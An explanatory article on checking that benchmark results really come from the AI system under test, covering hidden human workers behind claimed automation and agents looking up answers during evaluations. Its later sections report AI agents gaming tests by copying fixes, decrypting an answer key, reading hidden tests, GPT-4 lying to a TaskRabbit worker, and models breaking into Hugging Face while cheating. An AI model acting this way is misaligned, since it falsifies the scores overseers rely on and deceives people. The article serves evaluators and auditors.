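# Verifying that evaluated outputs really come from the AI system under test

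## What a test result claims about its source

Developers and outside testers usually report what an AI system can do as a score, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly, the number of software bugs it fixed or how often it refused a dangerous request. A benchmark is the set of tasks together with the rule for marking them. Every score comes with a claim, often unstated, about where the marked outputs came from. An output's provenance is its documented origin, meaning the system, inputs and people that produced it. A correct answer looks the same whether a model worked it out, a person typed it or a program copied it from the answer key, so nobody can tell the provenance from the score. Anyone who uses scores to buy, regulate or compare AI systems must either take the provenance on trust or check it some other way.

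The developer is the party that built the system. The evaluator runs or marks the test, and is often the developer itself. An auditor is an outsider who checks what either of them claims.

### Four claims in one score

Suppose a developer announces that its new system answered 450 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 90%. Whether the questions measure anything worth measuring is a separate problem with its own large literature. Even if all 450 answers are correct, the announcement also makes four claims about where the answers came from, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

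The claim of *identity* is that the named model, with the named settings, gave the answers. A model is defined by its weights, the learned numbers that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. For many of the most capable models, only the developer and its partners hold them, and everyone else uses an endpoint, a network address that takes a prompt and returns an answer without showing what runs behind it. In the example, the developer might name a small, cheap model while its endpoint passed the questions to a larger, more expensive one. The answers would be correct, but a customer who paid for the small model would not get them.

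Even if outputs come from the named model, they may not come from the same configuration of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may have quantised the model (rounded its weights to save memory) or may limit how much text it can work with.

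*Exclusivity* means that no undeclared person, tool, model or source helped. A model on its own only turns text into more text, so it nearly always has some help. The software around it, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts, is the scaffold. (Many writers also call this a harness, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use that word only for the machinery that hosts and grades the test.) The system under test is the model plus its declared scaffold, tools and settings. In the example, exclusivity fails if the model got 400 questions right and a contractor secretly supplied the other 50. US prosecutors alleged roughly this kind of hidden human help in 2025 with purchases made through the shopping app Nate.

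*Completeness* is the claim that the developer left no unfavourable runs out. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same system scores differently from one run to the next. Suppose its true average is 440 and each question has an independent 88% chance of a correct answer. A single run then reaches 450 about 9% of the time, but a developer that runs the test ten times and announces the best result has a better than 60% chance of reporting at least 450. Real systems tend to get the same questions right each time, so repetition alone usually raises the best score by less than this calculation implies. The reported 450 would still overstate the system's average, even though one run did produce it.

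*Integrity* is the claim that the record and the score are those of the run. The record is the transcript: the prompts, the model's outputs, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "log", which also covers data such as timestamps and error codes. If the run produced 430 correct answers and somebody then replaced 20 wrong answers with correct ones before marking, the file contains 450 correct answers and integrity has failed. Changing the file after the run falsifies the record, whereas a contractor who types in answers during the run is giving undeclared help, which breaches exclusivity.

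A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, gives some protection because changing a single answer changes the hash. If the developer publishes it on the day of the run, anyone can later use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not to find out how the answers got into the file.

*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, applies a stricter test of integrity. It accepts a number only if the agent computed it in the current run, from model outputs generated in that run. An agent that downloads a paper's released results and averages them correctly gets no credit, because the calculation would give the same number even if the paper's number were wrong.

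### Why declared help is legitimate

These claims do not require a model to work alone. If the developer had written "450 of 500, with web search and up to two hints per question from a mathematician", the search engine and the mathematician would be part of the system under test, and exclusivity would hold. People use models with search, other software and their own judgement, so it is reasonable to want to know how well the combination works. The developer was wrong to print the combined score under the model's name alone, because readers will compare it with the score of a rival that had no help.

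When a system gets repeated attempts at each question, one common measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts solves it. This is honest as long as k is reported beside the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document both the measure and how they combined the attempts, since the choice changes what the test measures. It also asks them to record which settings they tried and discarded.

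Even a truthfully labeled result may be ineligible, because a benchmark's rules may forbid help that the developer declares. A true label can also be too broad to be useful. For example, "with tools" covers both a calculator and a search engine that finds the answer key.

Published results rarely include every setting needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 of them for a handful of basic settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers 0.0%. A score with missing settings may still be correct, but the claim about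 which system produced it is so vague that there is little to check. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

Fuller labels would not be enough either. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme for disclosure and notes that a paper could get a full score even if its experiment was suspect.

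### What the evaluator gets to see

The form of access determines how much an evaluator can observe for itself instead of taking the developer's word. The table lists the forms by how much the evaluator sees, from least to most.

| Form of access | What the evaluator sees in the 500-question example | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The figure of 450 and whatever description comes with it | All four claims |
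| Submitted answers | The 500 answers, which the evaluator marks itself | Who or what wrote them, and how many other sets exist |
| Submitted transcripts | Each prompt, output and tool call | That the transcript is genuine, and that no worse one exists |
| Calls to an endpoint | Live answers to questions the evaluator sends | What runs behind the address |
| Code or weights run by the evaluator | The whole run, on the evaluator's own machines | That the developer sells or uses this same version |
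| Work on the developer's premises | Internal systems, records and staff | That the developer has shown everything relevant |

Of nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had a score from only one party, either the developer or someone else. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with publicly available weights, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of their scores for comparison models from other reports.

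When several organisations published a score on the same measure, their scores often differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set (94 of 181 groups). This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the threshold does not allow for chance variation and different settings will explain some of the gaps. Still, a score published by only one organisation deserves less confidence than its reported precision would imply.

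When a developer submits its system's answers, someone else can mark them, as the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did with Google DeepMind's solutions. Transcripts also show how the system reached each answer. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent (a system that plans and acts through tools over many steps) that fixes a software bug. The agent may have understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's own version history, and a pass mark does not show which.

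An evaluator that queries an endpoint instead of reading transcripts chooses the questions, watches the answers arrive and knows how many runs it made, so it has a complete record of its own test. But it may lose sight of the intermediate steps, and it cannot see the model. Providers often sell access under an alias, a fixed name that they can point at a new model at any time, and *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* treats this as a limit that outsiders cannot remove. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list a related problem that evaluators commonly face: providers swap in weaker or quantised models without notice when their servers are overloaded.

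Evaluators can remove that doubt by running the code or weights themselves, but either may already contain the answers. A scaffold may include a hidden answer file, or a model may have memorised the questions in training. With memorisation, all four claims are strictly true, since the named model did answer alone, but the score is still misleading because the model had already seen the questions. A private test set, made of questions the developer has never seen, guards against both problems.

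Writers on evaluation often classify access by how much of the model an evaluator can inspect or change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to retrain the model). These categories were made for finding dangerous abilities, and they map only loosely onto provenance, because an evaluator can have white-box access to the wrong model.

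### How a false claim comes about

A claim of 450 can be false without anyone lying. Most kinds of false claim have appeared on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in a computer's command line.

The mildest case is an honest error about how a result was produced. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that OpenBlock's agent OB-1 had run with altered time limits. The company said it had not known this broke the rules and reran the test with the correct limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that OB-1 immediately returned to first place.

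A developer can make a system look better by choosing which scores to publish, even when every score is true. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked models by user votes, and found that the site let a small group of favoured companies test many variants in private and publish the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. This kind of selection is a common worry partly because a developer can do it without anyone there thinking of it as deceit.

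An agent can also break the rules without its developer's knowledge. The developer may report 450 in good faith when the agent found some of the answers on the internet. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking and gives the affected attempt a score of zero. By contrast, Terminal-Bench removes a submission immediately if the submitters altered the test or gave their agent task-specific information. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, can count an agent's behavior as cheating even if the prompt didn't forbid it. Its category of "solution contamination" covers any case in which an agent solves a task with information beyond what the test intended and what the NIST researchers would expect to be available in the real setting. This seems right for provenance, because the score is equally wrong whether or not anyone told the agent to avoid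 the answers.

*CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in tasks from mathematics to office work, found that cheating is common among current agents. A clean result is only mildly reassuring, because it means that the agent did not take the particular opportunities it was given.

OB-1 also provides an example of deliberate deception. On another occasion, according to Terminal-Bench, the agent's program file contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The maintainers removed the entry and OpenBlock apologised publicly. In other cases, the files show what happened, but whether anyone intended it is a matter of judgement. An agent called Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test files during its own set-up. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by how it had adapted its code. The maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.

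The choice of check depends on this difference, because a method that catches carelessness may fail against someone who knows the method. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies partly on this basis. In their scheme, an audit of a few weeks takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. An audit that lasts months and draws on internal records can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. They cite financial auditing as a warning, because outside accountants have had far deeper access than AI evaluators usually get, yet have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

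## Hidden human workers

The simplest and oldest breach of exclusivity is a person secretly doing the machine's work. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, presented a life-sized chess-playing figure seated at a cabinet full of clockwork. Before a game, the exhibitor let spectators look inside the cabinet, but he controlled what they saw by opening its doors one at a time in an order he chose, while a human chess player inside slid out of view on a moving seat.

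Such suspicions can take years to settle even when they are unfounded. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some of its moves struck him as too human, and he demanded the logs of its calculations. IBM published them only after the match. Kasparov later analyzed the games with modern chess programs for a book and said his respect for the Deep Blue team had increased. Nobody has produced evidence that a person intervened.

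### Nate's shopping app

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to let people shop online with one tap. A customer would find a pair of sneakers on any shop's website, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and card details and place the order. Saniger promised investors that purchases would take under three seconds and that Nate could handle 10,000 transactions a day, according to the CBS News article *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*. He raised more than $40 million.

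In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, sued him. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines placed orders by hand. According to prosecutors, Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. They also allege that he told staff to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, saying the figures were a trade secret.

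In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. The SEC (2025) alleges he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and above 99% on the most important sites. The investor had no way to see the data behind these figures. In June 2021, the month in which Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

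Investors also tried the app, and an employee of one firm successfully made a purchase. But Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers would complete those investors' orders promptly. Since the company knew which customers were testing the app, even a fast order was weak evidence of automation.

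In October 2021 a tropical storm hit the Philippines and customers' purchases piled up. Saniger then had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). A storm in the Philippines should not delay software that runs in a data centre elsewhere, so an outsider who had tracked order times could have found the delay suspicious. Investors probably could not have noticed it, because Saniger allegedly had workers process investors' orders first.

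Even according to the government's indictment, as quoted in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025), bots completed purchases at some times and contractors at others. Nate began using the bots, which were scripts that worked only on websites for which someone had prepared them, in the autumn of 2021. The news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's AI in June 2022, and Nate closed in January 2023.

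Saniger has pleaded not guilty. He was free on a $250,000 bond in June 2026, when the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the case in *The First Real Test* (2026). Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for November 5. The SEC's civil suit had moved more slowly because the agency first had to serve him with papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

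### Presto and Builder.ai

Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In a settled order of January 2025, the SEC found that workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of orders placed through the version that used Presto's own speech recognition. For a time before that version, another company had owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit, and the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose this too. Presto therefore misdescribed whose speech recognition it was using, as well as hiding the human help.

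Presto also reported that its product handled nearly all orders without human intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. According to Gizmodo, Presto claimed in August 2023 that the product took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Four months later it claimed up to 95% without any intervention by *restaurant staff*, while its filings showed that people helped with about 70% of orders. Both of the later figures can be true, so an automation rate means little unless the company explains whose work counts as intervention.

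Builder.ai is a contested case. The London company sold custom-made apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. When it became insolvent in May 2025, posts on social media claimed that Natasha was actually 700 engineers in India, and news outlets repeated the story. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, then interviewed former employees and reported that the claim was false. They said a small team had built a real code generator on top of commercial language models, while hundreds of developers built customers' apps, as developers at any software agency do.

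Orosz's version is more credible because it comes from people who worked there, although former employees also have a reason to defend their own work. The company did have a history of overstating its use of AI. In 2019, when it was called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work the company credited to AI.

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which let customers leave without queuing at a till, caused a similar argument. Combs recalls a 2024 report by The Information that thousands of workers in India routinely had to step in. Amazon disputed this and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system. The important question is whether workers produced the outputs that the company credited to the machine. A large staff is weak evidence of this, because most AI companies pay people to label data or check samples.

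### Robots with remote operators

At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks and chatted with guests. Tesla employees helped control them remotely, and a guest heard one robot say that a human was assisting it. Someone watching a video of the robots could not have told which actions came from the machine and which from its operator.

In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot, IRON, that walked so smoothly that many viewers thought it was a person in a suit. XPeng's staff cut open the covering of a leg on stage, exposed the machinery and had the robot walk again. This was good evidence that nobody was inside, but it didn't show whether someone was steering the robot remotely or whether engineers had programmed the exact steps in advance. To rule those out, an inspector could block radio signals to the robot and then give it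 a task chosen on the spot.

### Timing and load tests

An evaluator who can only query an endpoint cannot inspect the system behind it, but can demand more work than people could do in the time allowed. Suppose the evaluator sends 500 new questions at once and requires a 300-word answer to each within one minute. The answers would total 150,000 words, so at 40 words a minute, about 3,750 people would have to type without a pause.

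The task would be even harder than that, because one person would need seven and a half minutes to write an answer. Seven or eight people would have to write different parts of it at the same time, without time to read the question. Even if the workers dictated at 150 words a minute, the job would still take 1,000 of them. But this protection weakens quickly as the deadline gets longer.

| Deadline for all 500 answers | People needed, typing 40 words a minute without a break |
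|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,750 |
| 10 minutes | 375 |
| 1 hour | 63 |
| 8 hours | 8 |

A load test for hidden workers has to send its requests all at once. If each order took a worker three minutes, the 10,000 transactions a day that Nate advertised would take 500 hours of work, which about 63 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The company allegedly had hundreds of workers. If 2,000 orders had arrived within a few seconds, from accounts that Nate did not recognise, the queue would have been hard to hide.

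The time taken by a single reply is weaker evidence. Presto's workers kept up with drivers' speech from another continent, so people can reply at a conversational pace. A slow reply could come from a person or from an overloaded AI service. A burst of 500 questions may also exceed the developer's limit on customer requests. If the evaluator arranges an exception, the developer learns when the test will happen.

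Hidden workers can cover the night by working in shifts or from different time zones, so service may not drop at night. Call centres in the Philippines and Romania, for example, are five or six hours apart. It is more promising to record speed and accuracy over several weeks and look for changes that follow the working day, public holidays or power cuts in one particular country. Nate's backlog was a change of this kind. The evaluator should interpret any match carefully, because demand for a shopping app also rises and falls with holidays, and a power cut can affect a data centre as well as a call centre. The evaluator should also use accounts that the developer cannot recognise, because the developer may give known evaluators better service than ordinary users.

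Internal records can establish whether hidden workers produced the outputs, which timing can only suggest. Payroll, call-centre invoices and records of who logged in from where would show that the workers existed, but not what they did. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly said after the June 2022 news report that Nate used people only for payment risks, labelling data, training and rare "edge cases". A payroll list alone could not have disproved this. An auditor would need to match individual orders to the workers who had them open, or to see the restricted dashboard, and few evaluators have the power to demand either.

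### Where these tests fail

A load test can detect human workers only if they start answering when the questions arrive. If the questions have leaked, people can write the answers weeks earlier and the endpoint can return them in seconds. A private test set prevents this only once, because the developer can store the questions when the evaluator sends them.

Fast answers also don't rule out people who only edit the model's output. In the 500-question example, a model could answer everything at once and flag its 50 lowest-confidence answers. Fifty specialists with one question each might then change a number or a multiple-choice letter within the minute. If they corrected 50 wrong answers, the score would rise by ten percentage points, although the model had written almost every word. People who steer the model type even less, and a mathematician's one-line hint could redirect hours of its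 research.

AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When such a task takes the agent hours, any overall deadline that gives it enough time also gives people time to help. An evaluator can instead time the individual steps, since few people could issue hundreds of sensible commands a few seconds apart for an entire afternoon. This only works if the transcript's timestamps are genuine, and it would miss a person who intervenes only once or twice.

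The agent may also hire people itself. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Such a worker would not be on the developer's payroll, so evaluators need to look for messages and payments in the agent's transcript.

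### Tests that exclude people

Some developers have reversed the CAPTCHA to admit AI agents and keep people out. A typical challenge would be to read a garbled paragraph, work out the sum it describes and return the result within two seconds. A person who cannot do this by hand can still use a program or a language model to pass the challenge, and then type whatever they like.

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, had an extreme form of this weakness. The security company Wiz found that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a human using a script. A challenge at entry shows only that an AI was available at that moment. To get evidence about the test itself, the evaluator would have to make every question such a challenge, which amounts to the load test and has the same limits.

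Software that claims to tell AI text from human text has a poor record, although it seems a more direct solution. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy; the detector had recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector as 98% accurate. AlgeriaTech reports that independent testing found an accuracy of about 53%. Guessing would score 50% if half the texts were human.

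Even an accurate detector of AI-written text would not show whether an answer came from the system under test. A contractor could copy answers from a rival's chatbot, which are also AI-written, or correct one number in the system's own answer without changing its style. Many benchmark answers are a single letter, a number or a few lines of code, with no style to analyse. Averaging over 500 answers has limited benefit, because a detector that misclassifies one of a writer's answers will probably misclassify the rest.

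### Enforcement against false AI claims

Lawyers call false claims about AI "AI washing", but US agencies prosecute them under old laws against deception. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on the liability of company directors, calls the Nate case "basically just a garden-variety fraud" and points out that securities law covers private companies too. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such cases brought by the FTC since 2024. In the thirteenth, three marketing firms sold what they said was an AI tool that picked up conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleges that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists at a markup. They would pay $930,000 under proposed settlements.

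Other companies have paid less. Presto paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary. Air AI, which allegedly made false claims about its conversational software and about customers' likely earnings, accepted an $18 million judgment in March 2026. According to the trade site Everything-PR, the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay, so they owe $50,000. Penalties this small are unlikely to deter a start-up that hopes to raise tens of millions.

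Executives personally face greater risks, including prison. The SEC accused the former head of the advertising firm Kubient of fabricating results for an AI product that detected fake views of advertisements. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. Saniger faces up to 20 years on each of two counts. But an indictment does not guarantee punishment. The electric truck maker Nikola paid $125 million over misleading claims, including a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Its founder received a presidential pardon in 2025.

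The cases probably discourage companies from flatly promising investors or customers that no humans are involved. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable figures, and one way to do that is to publish fewer of them. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) advises companies to keep records of their tests from the time they make a claim, which is more useful to auditors. She also notes that the US advertising industry's own review body, whose decisions do not have the force of law, has singled out demonstrations that imply a performance the AI cannot consistently deliver.

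Enforcement is also slow. Saniger allegedly began misleading investors in 2019, but he was not charged until 2025, more than two years after Nate had closed. The SEC is still looking for cases. Its enforcement chief told Reuters that it is examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But both agencies act mainly for people who lost money or bought something. If a research group hides the human help behind its leaderboard score but sells nothing, the agencies have no obvious victim to act for.

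## Undeclared tools and answers looked up during a test

Test-time lookup means finding a test's answers during the run instead of working them out. An agent that can browse the web or read files may do this without any person helping it. Unless the developer declares it, lookup breaches exclusivity just as using a hidden contractor would.

### Where the answers come from

The most obvious source of looked-up answers is a search engine. Benchmark developers often publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the test, many of them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Other people then copy the files elsewhere, so a search for a question can return the answer key.

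The answer may also be in the test environment, the files and programs that the agent has to work with. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that its agents had read the solution to a security exercise in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. This problem is inherent in coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix a bug that a public software project's programmers have already fixed. The project's version history records every change, so an evaluator who supplies the whole history also supplies the official fix.

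An agent with network access could also get its answer from a stronger model that the developer has not declared.

Lookup differs from training contamination, in which the test questions were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without searching, so the transcript shows no sign of contamination and cutting off network access doesn't prevent it. Lookup usually leaves traces in the transcript, and it can affect questions written after the model's training ended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, which turned out to be highly vulnerable to lookup.

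Agents can also obtain scores they have not earned by exploiting flaws in a benchmark.

### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

In 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations with an AI review tool, and people checked every success that the tool attributed to cheating. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often post walkthroughs of such exercises after the competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding a published flag or walkthrough three times, and its older model o3 did so once, but CAISI caught no other model doing this.

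In two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 read a later version of the code it was supposed to fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in some projects' histories, but not at the official fix for its own task.

According to NIST, models successfully looked up answers in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. NIST treats both figures as lower bounds because the tool used to find these cases may have missed some. The counts are a poor basis for ranking models because CAISI ran some models more often than others. CAISI also had not told the models that they couldn't look up flags. Attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

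### Copied fixes in coding tests

Looking up answers was far more common among some models released in 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a study by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

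Cursor has a commercial interest because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but that model did worst. When Cursor removed the history and restricted the network, Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and Opus 4.8 from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, conducted a larger audit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks and counted a violation only if the transcript showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

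Most of the recent fall came from agents no longer copying fixes from version histories. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute this change to better training because they did not test all the models under the same conditions. The newest models may have had less access to the answers.

### Scale AI's study of search agents

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Scale AI study, tested three search agents made by Perplexity on questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The researchers recorded every web address the agents retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if any of those addresses was for a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

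This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, around 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the contaminated questions, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

CAISI's *Background* says that blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15%. Readers could take this to mean the whole benchmark, but it refers only to the questions for which an agent had originally retrieved a Hugging Face copy. If 3.4% of questions lose 15 percentage points, the overall score falls by about half a point, which can still change the order of two closely matched systems.

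The 3% estimate could be too low or too high for other agents. The detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name, so it missed answers on any other site. But search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whether each retrieved page gave away the answer. On one benchmark, this detector found 83% of the leaks that human labelers had identified and raised no false alarms. The agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark that many exam-preparation sites reproduce, compared with about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA.

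Wang and colleagues also report that lookup can inflate scores by up to 4%, but this figure is much less certain. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% when its searches turned up no benchmark-related site. The comparison assumes that both groups of questions were equally hard. The agent saw the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so seeing answers could have added two points at most to its score.

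### BrowseComp and later cases

Evaluators cannot ban searching in tests such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, which measures how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web. Its answer key is public but encrypted. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Anthropic's model inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the key.

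Anthropic corrected the scores in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Improved detection software had flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent version. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran those questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong, which also lowered the score by about a quarter of a point. The size of the correction therefore depends on whether the evaluator marks flagged answers wrong or tests what the system can do without the leak.

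*Glasseek* (2026) uses a transcript to show that, in a later BrowseComp case, an agent found a public note reporting a spelling mistake in the benchmark's official answer and read the corrected answer there. The judge still marked the agent's final answer wrong. Evaluators who review only answers marked correct will miss cases like this, and so underestimate how often agents look up answers.

An agent's scaffold can also bring looked-up answers into a run. ForgeCode, an agent on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, starts by writing itself a file of instructions. Terminal-Bench found that in several attempts, ForgeCode had downloaded the solution and put it in that file.

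In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating on its cybersecurity tests had attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes searching the internet for solutions as one of the common methods. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate of cheating attempts of all kinds, including failed ones, as 14.1%.

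### Closing off the answers

To prevent a system from looking up answers, an evaluator first has to decide what outside help the task legitimately needs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that its agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in cybersecurity tests it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

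The next step is to restrict the network. A blocklist names forbidden sites and leaves the rest open. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) blocks five GitHub addresses, since most public code is stored there, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways around the restriction. An allow-list is stricter because it blocks every site except those it names. But if it includes sites for installing software, a model can still read later code, as o3 sometimes did by installing the newest version of a library.

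The strictest restrictions appear in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro that lets the agent's machine contact only the endpoint of the model under test. It also switches off web tools that the scaffold runs elsewhere, because restrictions on the agent's machine would not affect them. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the project it was supposed to repair in 25 of 642 attempts. The new rules prevented these downloads.

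The evaluator also has to remove answers from the test environment. Cursor and CAIS both replace a project's version history with a single snapshot from before the fix. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a newer benchmark for finding bugs, gives agents no version history and no internet access.

Someone then has to check that the cleaning worked. In one task, Luo and colleagues had removed the official fix from the history, and repeating the agent's original steps no longer retrieved it. But a copy of the hidden tests remained elsewhere in the environment, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The evaluator therefore needs to run the agent afresh after each repair, rather than only repeat the known shortcut.

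Isolation can also fail outright. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

These measures apply only to machines the evaluator controls. If the developer runs a search engine behind its endpoint, the evaluator cannot block it. The evaluator can ask about something that happened that morning, and a specific correct answer would be strong evidence that the system has access to live information. A wrong answer would not rule out a search engine, because the developer could switch it on only for certain questions.

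### What a lower score under isolation means

Evaluators often estimate the effect of lookup by running a test with and without network access, but the difference between the two runs also includes chance variation. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Those 15 roughly indicate how many results change for other reasons, so chance explains little of the drop.

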